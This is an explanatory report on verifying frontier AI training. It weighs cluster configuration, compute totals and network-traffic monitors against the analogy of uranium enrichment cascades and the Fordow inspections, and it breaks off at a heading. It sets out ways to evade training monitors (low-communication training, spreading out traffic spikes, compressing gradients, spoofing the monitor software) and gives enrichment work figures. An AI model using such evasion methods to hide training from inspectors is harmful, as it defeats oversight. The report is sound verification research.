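# Cluster configuration and total compute as evidence of frontier AI training

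## What training needs from hardware and what an outsider can observe

Frontier AI training uses close to the largest amount of computation that anyone has used to train a model at the time. It occupies many thousands of specialised processors for weeks or months. Governments, and researchers who study how states might police an agreement on AI, want to know when such a run is under way, but whoever is training may prefer not to disclose it. An outsider relying on physical evidence can estimate an actor's aggregate compute, which is the total computing capacity of all the AI chips that a state or company holds, wherever they are. The outsider can also examine the cluster configuration, which is how many chips are on one site, how much power the site draws, and how fast and in what pattern the network connects the chips. Which of the two is better evidence depends on what a training run requires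 of its hardware.

For most of the last fifteen years, cluster configuration and total compute have led to the same conclusions about frontier training. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the compute behind the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, mainly because of larger single machines, which by then held more than 100,000 chips. The two kinds of evidence lead to different conclusions when an actor owns many chips but scatters them, or gathers them in one place for another purpose, such as inference (running a finished model to produce outputs).

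### Chips, nodes and networks

An AI chip is a processor that performs many multiplications and additions at once. Engineers count its work in floating-point operations (FLOP) and its speed in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of about 1e15 (one quadrillion) FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Analysts use it as a common unit ("H100-equivalents") when they add up chips of different makes. A frontier model is far too large for the memory of one chip, so many chips have to share the model and the work, which makes the network between them important.

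A node is a group of chips that work as one unit and exchange data with other nodes. The interconnect consists of the links inside nodes, which are short and very fast, and the links between nodes, which are slower. In the experiments at Nvidia reported in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), each chip could exchange 900 gigabytes per second with the other chips in its group of 72, over Nvidia's NVLink connections, and a nominal 100 gigabytes per second with chips outside the group.

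Topology is the pattern in which links join the nodes. The two dominant patterns at large scale are the Clos network and the torus. A Clos network stacks layers of switches in a tree with many parallel branches, so traffic between any two chips can take several paths. A torus connects each chip directly to its neighbours in a grid whose edges wrap around, as in the clusters Google builds from its own chips.

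*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a Meta cluster of about 24,000 H100s in one building. Each server held eight chips, and each rack held two servers. Meta connected 192 racks into a pod of 3,072 chips, within which every chip could send at full speed at the same time, and connected eight pods to form the cluster. The top layer of switches, which linked the pods, had an oversubscription ratio of 1:7, meaning that it could carry only a seventh of the traffic that the chips beneath it could produce.

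### One step of pretraining

Pretraining is the first stage of training and the one that requires the most communication between chips. In this stage, a model learns from a large body of data, usually by predicting the next fragment of text. The model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, and the largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion of them. Training adjusts the parameters by repeating the same step many times.

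1. In the forward pass, the chips push a batch of text through the model layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its input by its parameters and hands the result to the next. The last layer yields predictions, and a single number, the loss, measures how wrong they are.
2. In the backward pass, the chips work back from the loss through the layers and calculate, for each parameter, how a small change in it would alter the loss. These values are the gradients.
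3. In gradient synchronization, the copies of the model combine what each has learned. A large run keeps many copies, each with its own share of the batch and so with its own gradients, and the chips average them over the network.
4. In the update, every copy shifts its parameters according to the averaged gradients. All copies are then identical again, and the next step can begin.

The figures for Llama 3 show how much network capacity training needs. A standard rule, given in Sevilla, Heim and colleagues' guide to estimating training compute, allows six FLOP per parameter per token for the forward and backward passes together. A batch of 16 million tokens then takes roughly 4e19 FLOP, which Meta's 16,384 chips would finish in about six seconds at the speed it reported. The full run would take about a million such steps. In each step, every copy of the model has to combine about 1.6 terabytes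 of gradients with those of the other copies, since Meta kept gradients in 32-bit form. Inside the building, that traffic spreads over thousands of links. If half the chips had instead been in another city, connected by a single line carrying 10 gigabits per second, sending one set of gradients one way would have taken more than twenty minutes, and the chips would have been idle over 99% of the time.

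*Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) notes that data move in bursts because all chips synchronize at the same time, and that one chip running 10% slow makes the whole run 10% slow. It cites a ByteDance run in which productive use of the chips fell from 40% to 30% of peak as a few of them gradually lost speed.

### Which chips have to talk, and how often

Developers divide the work in several ways at once, and these ways put very different loads on the network.

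In data parallelism, each copy of the model processes different text, and the copies must exchange gradients once per step. Pipeline parallelism splits the model between layers. Each group of chips holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next group, so data moves only across the boundaries between groups. Tensor parallelism splits the layers themselves. Several chips each hold a slice of the same table of parameters, multiply by their slice, and must combine their partial results before the calculation can continue. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, this happens after every one or two matrix multiplications, so tensor parallelism requires the most frequent communication.

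Tensor parallelism needs the fastest links partly because it communicates often, and partly because that communication is hard to overlap with computation. Chips can send gradients for one layer while computing those for another, which hides much of the delay. In tensor parallelism, the next multiplication needs the result in transit, so the chips can do little but wait. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that tensor parallelism across eight chips is 10 to 30 times slower in a server without NVLink.

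In fully sharded data parallelism, the chips also divide up the storage of the parameters and have to collect them again for each small portion of the batch. Fan and colleagues calculate that this moves at least one and a half times as much data as plain data parallelism, but the chips can fetch parameters before they need them, which reduces the delay from the extra traffic. The large Llama 3 run used a version of this method, with eight-way tensor, 16-way pipeline and 128-way data parallelism, which multiply to 16,384 chips.

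Meta keeps tensor-parallel traffic within a rack and pipeline traffic within a zone of the network, and lets only data-parallel traffic cross between buildings, according to its paper *Scheduling and Sharding Considerations for Network Efficiency* (2024). A run therefore needs extremely fast links only within small groups of chips. Those links come with any standard high-end AI server, so finding them is almost no evidence of frontier training. A cluster built for one huge run could differ from a warehouse of separate machines in the network connecting the servers, which joins thousands of chips.

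### The largest possible run

The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP that go into it. For a given set of chips the upper limit is

largest run = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time.

Utilization is the share of peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic rather than being lost to waiting for memory or the network. Meta achieved 38 to 43% on Llama 3. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, takes 30 to 50% as typical of large distributed runs, while *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives 40 to 70% for frontier models.

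A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 1e15 FLOP per second, performs about 3e26 FLOP if it runs at 35% utilization for 100 days (8.64 million seconds). That is roughly eight times the training compute of the largest Llama 3 model and three times 1e26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model to pass 1e26 FLOP.

If the same chips were split across 100 sites of 1,000 each, with no usable connection between them, the aggregate compute would not change, but each site could train only its own model. In 100 days the owner would get 100 runs of about 3e24 FLOP, each less than a tenth the size of the Llama 3 run. Training for longer would not help much. A single site would need 27 years to reach 3e26 FLOP, and Epoch AI notes that training runs rarely exceed six months because the hardware and methods go out of date.

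Total compute limits how large a training run can be, and the cluster's configuration determines whether a single run can reach that limit. The total alone is therefore enough to rule out some runs. An actor with 1,000 chips of this kind cannot complete a 3e26 FLOP run within a year, however the chips are arranged. An actor with 100,000 might be able to, depending on the configuration.

There is a wide range of cases between a single cluster and 100 isolated sites, because a poor network usually lowers utilization before it prevents a run altogether. Fan and colleagues tripled a job from 4,096 to 12,288 chips on a good network and kept 98% of the speed per chip. If the 100 sites had weak links and managed a joint utilization of 3.5%, the combined run would still total 3e25 FLOP. Joining the sites yields more FLOP than using one of them once joint utilization passes 0.35%. Comparing FLOP alone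 overstates the benefit of joining, since extra copies of the model usually mean larger batches, and beyond some size a larger batch improves training very little. Even so, complete isolation is an extreme assumption, and low-communication training, in which nodes synchronize rarely or send compressed updates, makes it less realistic.

Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that training runs above about 2e28 FLOP could not use the hardware then available efficiently within three months, however well it was arranged, because moving data would take longer than the arithmetic. A more generous assumption about how batch sizes can grow raised the limit to around 3e30 FLOP. Both figures are far above the 3e26 FLOP in the example.

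### Three things that configuration can mean

"Configuration" covers three properties that can vary independently: concentration (how many chips are at one site), network capacity (how much data the installed links can carry), and topology. Some of these are much easier for an outsider to observe than others.

Concentration is the most visible of these needs. Patel and colleagues used overhead images of campuses, where cooling towers and water pipes indicate roughly how much heat a site can shed. They estimated close to 200 megawatts for a group of three buildings at one Google campus, and could also measure the distances between campuses. An observer can then use power to estimate the number of chips. The section on clusters in Epoch AI's *Estimation* calculates a site's power by multiplying the rated power of a chip by the number of chips, an allowance for other hardware, and the ratio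 of the site's total power use to that of its computers. For 100,000 H100s at 700 watts, with Epoch's allowance of 1.82 and a site ratio of 1.2, the answer is about 150 megawatts. An observer does this calculation in reverse and has to guess the type of chip, which can shift the result considerably because newer chips do more work per watt. The method also assumes that AI chips fill the site.

Network capacity depends on switches and cables inside the building, which photographs from above do not show. Two buildings with the same number of chips and the same power draw can differ completely in their top layer of switches. Leaks, purchase records or job advertisements may give hints, but a reliable answer requires an inspection or an instrument on site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its scheme for checking compliance mainly on such access,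 including sensors that record power use and devices that intercept traffic between chips, along with whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. It treats satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements.

A cluster can host a single large training run even if the top layer of its network is oversubscribed, meaning that it has less bandwidth than the layers below it. Even an inspector who examined the switches could wrongly conclude otherwise. Meta oversubscribed the top layer of its cluster on purpose, and Meta (2024) describes a scheduler that divides a job so that as little traffic as possible crosses that layer. The Llama 3 run, one of the best-documented large runs, used more than 16,000 chips in pods of 3,072, so it must have spread over at least six pods and constantly sent traffic across the oversubscribed layer.

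Learning a cluster's network topology also takes an inspection or a set of plans, and topology is the least informative feature to check. *On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance* (McClure, Wilson et al., 2026) mathematically compares two designs, the Clos and the torus, on the three main exchange patterns in training. With realistic link speeds, the Clos performed better at large scale on two of them, including the averaging of gradients, and the torus performed better on the third, in which every chip collects data from every other. The model omits network queues, power and physical layout, so the margins are rough, but training does not require either design. Both also have uses beyond training. Data centre designers adopted the Clos as a general-purpose network long ago, and the torus comes from scientific supercomputers. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication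 Alignment* (2025) describes a training cluster with more than 2,000 nodes under three layers of switches as similar to other modern data centres.

### How much a sign is worth

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. It is the probability of an observation if frontier training is under way, divided by its probability if it is not. An observation with a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way. Multiplying the odds of frontier training before the observation by the ratio gives the odds after it.

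Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst thinks one in ten of a set of large AI sites is doing frontier training, so the odds are 1 to 9.

| Observation at a site (invented numbers) | Probability if training | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Chance of training afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws more than 100 megawatts | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 15% |
| Draws less than 100 megawatts | 5% | 40% | 0.125 | 1.4% |
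| Fast network joins all chips on the site | 90% | 15% | 6 | 40% |

Training almost requires high power in this example, yet finding it raises the analyst's estimate only from 10% to 15%, because most innocent sites draw as much. Its absence is far more informative and nearly clears the site. In general, if every training site shows a sign, the likelihood ratio for finding it is 1 divided by the share of innocent sites that show it too, so the ratio depends only on how common the sign is elsewhere. The engineering facts about tensor parallelism and gradient traffic therefore settle only the numerator, while the denominator depends on what else people build.

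The ratio also depends on which other sites the analyst uses for comparison. Most data centres in a country are small, and perhaps one in a hundred draws over 100 megawatts, so the same observation would have a ratio of 95 when compared with all of them. Among large AI sites the ratio is only 1.6, so an analyst who has already narrowed the search to those sites can learn little more from power draw. The analyst also cannot multiply the ratios for power draw, cooling equipment and floor area as though they were independent findings, because all three follow from the number of chips in the building.

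## What centrifuge cascade layout revealed about uranium enrichment

For decades, nuclear inspectors have used two kinds of evidence: the number of centrifuges a country has to enrich uranium, and how pipes connect them. The same machines can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. Simulations from 2008 and an incident in Iran in 2023 suggest that inspectors can learn much less from the piping than the Federation of American Scientists' *Gas Centrifuge Technology* implies. According to that paper, the difference between a plant that makes fuel and one that makes bomb material is how the centrifuges are interconnected. Taken literally, that would make layout almost conclusive evidence, and anyone who wants to monitor AI training might hope for as much from the layout of a cluster.

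### How centrifuges form a cascade

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Almost all of the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors need 3 to 5% uranium-235. The Belfer Center's *The Iran War* explains that weapon designers prefer more than 90% because a bomb then needs the least uranium. A nuclear explosive is possible in theory at about 20%, but it would need too much uranium to be practical.

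A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, crowd towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the centre richer in uranium-235. A single machine has only a small effect. *Enrichment processes*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives the example of a rotor 10 centimetres in radius that turns 800 times a second. The gas at the wall experiences more than 250,000 times the force of gravity, yet the ratio of the two isotopes differs by only about 15% between the centre and the wall.

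*Enrichment Cascades*, by Barzashka and Oelrich, describes how plants join many centrifuges into a cascade. Machines working in parallel form a stage. They all receive the same gas, and each splits it into a slightly enriched stream and a slightly depleted one. The enriched stream moves on to the next stage, and the depleted stream goes back to the previous one. Fresh gas, called the feed, enters partway along the cascade. The stages above that point raise the concentration of uranium-235, and the stages below it recover more uranium-235 before the remaining gas leaves as waste, called tails.

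The number of machines in a stage determines how much gas it can handle, and the number of stages determines how far the concentration rises. Most cascades taper towards both ends because the flow is greatest where the feed enters. An ideal cascade, which real plants only approximate, needs the fewest machines for a given job. In it, gases of different concentrations never mix, since mixing undoes separation the machines have already done.

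Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, reconstructed the standard Iranian cascade of the time from figures given in an interview by the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. The cascade had 164 machines in 15 stages. Feed entered at the fifth stage, which had 24 machines, and the last stage probably had only one. The product was 3.5% uranium-235.

A cascade for weapons material is longer and narrows much further than one for reactor fuel. Each stage of an ideal cascade multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by the same factor. Enriching natural uranium to 3.5% raises that ratio about fivefold, while enriching it to 90% raises it about 1,240-fold, so reaching 90% takes about 4.4 times as many enriching stages (the logarithm of 1,240 divided by the logarithm of 5). With tails of 0.4%, a kilogram at 3.5% requires about 10 kg of natural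 uranium and a kilogram at 90% requires 280 kg, so the flow at the top of a weapons cascade is a tiny fraction of the flow at the bottom.

States that made weapons material have usually connected several cascades in series instead of building a single long one. Glaser gives the machine counts for a Pakistani design that was intended for Libya and came to light in a South African court case. Two blocks of 1,968 machines each enrich natural uranium to 3.5%. A block of 1,312 machines then takes the product to 20%, a block of 456 takes it to 60%, and a block of 128 takes it to 90%. Since 1,968 is 12 times 164, Glaser infers that the first two blocks are enlarged versions of the ordinary fuel cascade. About two thirds of the machines in this weapons plant therefore do the same job as those in a fuel plant.

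### Most of the work comes before 4%

The separative work unit (SWU) measures the effort of enrichment. It depends on the masses of feed, product and tails (F, P and W) and on the share of uranium-235 in each (x_F, x_P and x_W):

separative work = P × V(x_P) + W × V(x_W) − F × V(x_F)

where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x)).

V, the value function, is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope, so the formula measures how much the process separates the isotopes. With masses in kilograms, the result is in SWU. The masses follow from the conservation of uranium. F equals P plus W, and the uranium-235 in the feed equals the combined uranium-235 in the product and tails.

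Take 1 kg of product at 90%, tails of 0.3% and natural uranium at 0.711%. The feed has to be 218.25 kg, which leaves 217.25 kg of tails. The values of V are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, and the work comes to

1.758 + 217.25 × 5.771 − 218.25 × 4.869 ≈ 193 SWU.

If the operator starts with uranium at 4% instead, the feed is only 24.24 kg, V for the feed is 2.924, and the work is

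1.758 + 23.24 × 5.771 − 24.24 × 2.924 ≈ 65 SWU.

| Step, with tails of 0.3% | Uranium going in | Uranium coming out | Work | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium to 4% | 218 kg | 24.2 kg | 128 SWU | 66% |
| 4% to 90% | 24.2 kg | 1 kg | 65 SWU | 34% |

Enriching uranium from 0.7% to 4% takes two thirds of the effort needed to reach 90%, because the machines have to process much more gas at the start. They begin with 218 kg for each kilogram of final product, and by 4% only a ninth of that is left.

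The last step takes even less work if the operator is willing to waste material. With tails of 2% instead of 0.3%, enriching uranium from 4% to 90% takes about 34 SWU per kilogram of product, but it uses 44 kg of feed instead of 24 kg. Most of the enrichment work for a weapon has therefore already been done in a stock of reactor fuel material, and its owner can finish the rest faster by using more of the stock.

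### What a fuel cascade can make without new pipes

Glaser compared two methods that a state with many 164-machine cascades, all piped for 3.5% enrichment, could use to make weapons material as fast as possible if it did not try to hide the effort. He modelled a centrifuge with a capacity of about 2.5 SWU a year, similar to the P-1, an early aluminium machine that Pakistan used and Iran copied.

In batch recycling, the operator feeds the product of one cascade back in without changing the piping. In Glaser's simulation, a cascade designed to turn natural uranium into 3.5% product turned 3.5% feed into 16.3% product. A second pass, with the gas fed in more slowly, raised this to 91.1%. Three cascades on the first pass supplied enough feed for one on the second. The first pass reached steady operation within one or two days, and the second exceeded 90% after about three and a half days. Much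 of the enriched uranium is wasted, since the tails of the two passes still contain 2.0% and 7.6% uranium-235.

The other method is cascade interconnection, for which Glaser used the Pakistani design. The operator re-pipes about a third of the machines so that each block feeds the next and the tails return to a lower block, which keeps already enriched material in the system.

| Glaser's results for uranium at about 90% | Batch recycling | Interconnected cascades |
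|---|---|---|
| From natural uranium: output of 6,000 machines in a year | 38–40 kg | 91 kg |
| Natural uranium needed per kilogram | 930 kg | 280 kg |
| From 3.5% uranium: output of 2,000 machines in a year | 107–113 kg | 93 kg |
| 3.5% uranium needed per kilogram | 90 kg | 32 kg |

For a state that starts with natural uranium, batch recycling yields less than half as much enriched uranium as interconnected cascades and uses more than three times as much natural uranium. Glaser thought interconnecting the cascades would be worth the delay even if the re-piping took several months.

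Batch recycling becomes slightly faster when it starts from a stock of uranium enriched to 3.5%, because no machine capacity is used to recover the uranium-235 left in the tails. It uses nearly three times as much feed, but the feed already exists. Four unmodified cascades with a total of 656 machines could make 35 to 37 kg a year.

Glaser had to estimate the machines' performance because most centrifuge data are secret. His cascade model also tracks only the balance of materials. The yearly outputs assume that the machines run without interruption, so a real plant would probably produce less. The comparison between the methods is more reliable than the absolute figures because both methods use the same model machine.

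The connections between centrifuges therefore distinguish a fuel plant from a weapons plant only if the weapons plant was built to make weapons material efficiently from natural uranium. Pipes laid out that way are strong evidence of a weapons purpose, because there are few civilian reasons to enrich to 90%. Pipes suited to 3.5% are much weaker evidence of peaceful use, and weaker still when the owner holds a large stock of enriched uranium. Glaser recommended keeping such stocks small.

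### Fordow, January 2023

Fordow is an underground enrichment plant in Iran. In November 2022, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, that it would connect two of the plant's cascades to enrich uranium from up to 5% to up to 60%. The cascades had operated separately, and each had 166 IR-6 centrifuges, a more advanced type than the P-1. Inspectors confirmed on 22 November that the two were operating as connected cascades. One had modified pipework, which made its arrangement easier to change.

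The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), dated 1 February, reports that inspectors on an unannounced visit on 21 January found the two cascades connected in a way "substantially different" from the one Iran had declared. The feed and the declared product were the same as before. Iran then told the agency that it had made the change on 16 January, after an unannounced inspection earlier that day. The IAEA replied that Iran's failure to declare the change beforehand was inconsistent with Article 45 of its safeguards agreement, the treaty under which the agency inspects Iranian sites. In *IAEA Chief Sounds Alarm on Iran Nuclear Progress*, Davenport (2023) reports that the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation blamed a mistake by an inspector. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States sided with the agency.

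On 22 January, the day after the discovery, inspectors took samples where the product leaves the process. In its next report, on 28 February, the IAEA disclosed that the samples contained uranium particles enriched to as much as 83.7%. That was well above the declared 60% and, as Davenport notes, high enough for a weapon.

Iran attributed the particles to "unintended fluctuations", which it said might have occurred when production at 60% began in November or when staff replaced a feed cylinder. The Institute for Science and International Security doubted this in its *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2023), noting that Iran had reported earlier fluctuations at its pilot plant and should have done the same here if the high enrichment was an accident.

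The IAEA tested Iran's account by sampling the cylinder that had collected all the 60% product since November and by comparing Iran's operating data with its own measurements. The sample, taken on 26 February, showed that the contents were still no more than 60% enriched. In its report of 31 May, the agency judged the information "not inconsistent" with Iran's explanation and had no further questions at that stage. It had found no sign that Iran was accumulating uranium above 60%, but it could not confirm that no material had gone missing until it had evaluated its yearly inventory check, which was still under way. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, including Fordow, in June 2025, and Iran had still not let inspectors return to the bombed sites by November 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

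Inspectors could tell from the pipes at Fordow that Iran had made an undeclared change, but only because they had Iran's declaration for comparison. Iran had already declared that it would interconnect the two cascades to make 60% enriched uranium. An observer without the declaration would have seen two connected cascades both before and after 16 January.

The evidence of how pure the product was came from the particles and the cylinder, not from the layout. The IAEA did not establish that the new connections had produced the particles, and Iran mentioned other causes in its explanation. The IAEA cited the episode as proof that it could detect changes in time. It found this one within five days, but it depended on Iran for the date.

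### How far the comparison with AI clusters holds

A plant's SWU capacity corresponds to aggregate compute. Both are the number of machines multiplied by the output of each, and analysts can convert different models to a common unit. Both also limit what an owner can produce, however the machines are arranged. With 100 machines of Glaser's type, which provide 250 SWU a year, an owner can make at most about 1.3 kg of 90% uranium a year from natural uranium at 0.3% tails. Similarly, an owner of 1,000 AI chips cannot complete a frontier run within a year.

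How much a cascade can produce depends on the uranium its owner already has. The same 100 machines could make more than 7 kg a year from plentiful 4% uranium if the operator left 2% in the tails. The nearest equivalent in AI is a partly trained model. A developer can save it and continue training on other chips, so the work seen at the second site is only a fraction of the total. Inspectors can weigh cylinders of uranium, but a saved model is a file that anyone with access can copy.

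Capacity also adds up more easily in enrichment than in AI training. If 30 small plants each make a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium, the owner can collect all 30 kg by lorry. Thirty small models do not add up to one large model. Total capacity is therefore better evidence of what a state could do with centrifuges than of what it could do with chips.

The pipes in a cascade correspond to the interconnect in a computing cluster. Both determine what a given number of machines can achieve together, and neither is visible from above. But the shape of a cascade depends on the concentration its designer wants, so an inspector who sees it can work out roughly what the plant is for. Training does not require any particular network topology. A cascade piped for 90% enrichment has a higher likelihood ratio than a fast network, because almost no innocent plant would have such a cascade, while many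 innocent data centres may have a fast network.

Batch recycling is the closest parallel to low-communication training. In both cases, the operator accepts some waste to get a result the installation was not designed for. By Glaser's figures, batch recycling from natural uranium takes 387 SWU per kilogram, compared with 165 SWU for interconnected cascades. A state that uses it to avoid pipes that would reveal its intentions therefore needs about 2.3 times the capacity for the same output, which makes it easier to catch by counting centrifuges. If the state starts with uranium enriched to 3.5%, it needs no extra capacity, and inspectors can then infer almost nothing about its intentions from ordinary pipes.

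The same reasoning applies to clusters. The lack of a fast network is good evidence against a frontier training run if training over slow links wastes most of the compute, because the actor would then need far more chips than usual. If little compute is wasted, the lack of a fast network is weak evidence, and the analyst has to rely on the number of chips.

The parallel is imperfect because an operator recycling uranium can store it for months between passes, while the nodes in a low-communication run have to stay in contact throughout, even if they exchange data only occasionally.

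### Where the comparison breaks down

Enriched uranium carries a physical record of its purity. Inspectors could still find the particles at Fordow after the process that made them had ended, and the cylinder held three months of accumulated product. AI chips keep no comparable record of their use. A chip used for three months in a frontier training run is physically much like one used for three months to run a chatbot for customers. Logs and saved models may survive, but the owner controls both and can delete them. Evidence of how the chips are used would therefore have to come mostly from measurements taken while they are running.

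The IAEA's inspectors also had regular access inside the Fordow plant, could arrive at two hours' notice and had the right to be told of changes in advance. No international body has comparable rights over AI data centres, although some treaty proposals would create them.

Knowing that a plant exists reveals little about its layout if inspectors can't enter it. In the same November 2026 report, Reuters described the IAEA as increasingly concerned about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared but had not let the agency inspect.

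Access to a plant does not give inspectors a reliable count of a country's centrifuges either. In June 2022, at Iran's request, the IAEA removed 27 cameras and other monitoring equipment from Iranian sites, and by February 2023 it had been unable to verify centrifuge production for two years. It could not rule out that Iran had made many more centrifuges than the agency had previously observed. Inspectors then knew the layout of the declared plants far better than the total number of machines in the country. Outside observers of AI, by contrast, usually have a rough count of the chips at a large site but cannot see its network.

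Another difference is that 90% enrichment means the same thing in every decade, whereas the size of a frontier training run keeps rising. A cluster large enough for a frontier run when it opened may be too small two years later, so inspectors would have to keep revising which layouts they consider suspicious.

The comparison between cascades and AI clusters is weakest when an operator switches from one use to another. To change what a cascade produces, an operator has to alter pipes or valves, or at least feed in different material and wait days for the flow to settle. The modified pipework at Fordow made such changes easier, and Iran said it made one on the same day as an inspection, but the new connections were still in place when the inspectors came back. On an AI cluster with a suitable network, the operator can stop serving a finished model and start training another by loading different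 software. Inspectors who examined the switches and cables before and after would find the same configuration.

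## How network traffic differs between training and inference

When the operator of an AI cluster switches from inference to training, the network traffic changes even though the cables stay the same. Copies of a model in training exchange gradients at every step, whereas copies serving users work independently because each user's answer doesn't depend on anyone else's. A meter on the right cables should therefore show whether the cluster is being used for training or inference, but how well this works depends on the size of the difference in traffic and where the meter is placed.

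### Gradients and tokens

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A node in their calculation holds a full copy of the model. At two bytes per gradient, each node has to send

671 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 terabytes

in every step, and it receives as much back. They assume a step of ten seconds, which is only an order of magnitude because real steps vary widely. The result is 134 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in each direction, or on the order of 1e11 bytes per second.

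For inference, they take a node of 72 chips. The only data that must cross its boundary are tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. Each chip handles up to roughly 10,000 tokens per second on existing hardware, and a token takes two bytes, so the node needs

72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 megabytes

per second (MB/s), or on the order of 1e6 bytes. Training thus needs about 100,000 times as much traffic across the boundary as inference does.

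Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) had made a similar estimate from Meta's published figures for the largest Llama 3 model and found an even wider gap.

| | Scher and Thiergart, Llama 3 | Sarbakysh and Moskvin, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in a node | 128 | 72 |
| Gradients per step | 0.81 terabytes | 1.34 terabytes |
| Time per step | 6.2 seconds | 10 seconds (assumed) |
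| Training traffic, each direction | 131 GB/s | 134 GB/s |
| Tokens per chip per second in inference | about 310 | 10,000 |
| Inference traffic | 85 kB/s | 1.4 MB/s |
| Training traffic divided by inference traffic | 1.5 million | 93,000 |

The training figures agree partly by luck, since one step time is a guess. The inference figures differ 16-fold, mainly because the later estimate assumes each chip handles about 30 times as many tokens. The gap between training and inference traffic therefore narrows whenever inference speeds up more than training.

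The two-byte figure also leaves out the formatting that a commercial service adds to each token before sending it to the customer. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, puts the total at about 250 bytes per token. At that size, 256 chips that together generate 385,000 tokens per second would send 96 MB/s to customers. The share from 72 of those chips would be 27 MB/s, about 1/5,000 of the training traffic in the DeepSeek-R1 estimate.

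Low-communication training could eliminate the remaining gap between training and inference traffic. Scher and Thiergart consider a Llama-sized run in which each node sends a hundredth of the data a hundredth as often. Each 128-chip node would need only 13 MB/s, while the same number of chips serving customers would send out 48 MB/s by Cankaya's figures. An inspector could then no longer tell training from inference by volume alone, unless the operator added the formatting outside the metered boundary so that only bare tokens crossed it. The direction of traffic would also help, because gradients flow equally both ways, whereas most of a chatbot's traffic flows out.

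### The July 2026 experiment

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also measured the difference on real hardware. They used two nodes on Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100s (the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100), joined by a 12.5 GB/s Ethernet link. A small program on each node counted the bytes and packets that passed, and a database recorded the counts every 15 seconds. The published traffic figures are mostly five-minute averages.

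The two training runs fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters for 400 steps, and then a Mixtral model with 3.7 billion. Both used fully sharded data parallelism across the two nodes, which adds traffic and somewhat widens the contrast with inference. The inference runs used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that wrote answers of up to 1,024 tokens, an image generator, and a video generator that made clips of about five seconds.

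They then tried to evade their own monitor by training the smaller Llama model with DiLoCo, a low-communication method, and synchronizing the nodes only every 500 steps.

| Workload | Traffic between the two nodes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2–3 GB/s, continuous |
| Low-communication training | almost none, with spikes of 150–200 MB/s |
| Image generation | peaks near 700 kB/s |
| Video generation | lower than for images, with longer pauses |
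| Text generation | about 10 kB/s |

Ordinary training produced at least 200,000 times as much traffic as text generation and about 3,000 times as much as image generation at its peaks. One chart shows a training average nearer 1 GB/s, but even at that rate training would produce far more traffic than inference. The low-communication run cut the total from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its spikes still far exceeded anything in the inference runs. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose an alarm for traffic that stays above 1 MB/s or adds up to more than 2 gigabytes in an hour, which the low-communication run would have triggered.

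A more determined evader could spread the traffic spikes out over time. At 2 GB/s, the ordinary run would have needed about 80 minutes to move its 10 terabytes. If the low-communication run took equally long, its 100 gigabytes would average 20 MB/s, so smoothing alone would not be enough. Compressing the data as well might bring it below the threshold. Scher and Thiergart cite a method that shrank gradients 117-fold without harming fine-tuning, which would cut the average to about 0.2 MB/s. Nobody has shown that this combination trains a good model, and a larger model would have more gradients to send. Still, the experiment shows only that the monitor catches a simple version of low-communication training.

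The alarm can also give false positives. Loading a model onto the chips briefly pushed traffic above 1 MB/s. The hourly limit of 2 GB works out to an average of 0.56 MB/s, so an image service that stayed at its peak of 0.7 MB/s would exceed that limit too.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their set-up was far from a production cluster. It had four chips, and the models fitted on one or two. The monitor covered only the main network connection and the links inside each server. It ran as ordinary software on the inspected party's own machines, and they call it "trivially spoofable" in this form. They did not test reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference with a little conventional training, or methods that update only a small share of a model's parameters. Both could send much less data between nodes than full pretraining. They also left out research experiments and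 non-AI work such as weather simulation, so the false-alarm rate in a real data centre is unknown. Scher, who had proposed limits of this kind, supervised the project, so it was not an independent test.

### What inference clusters install

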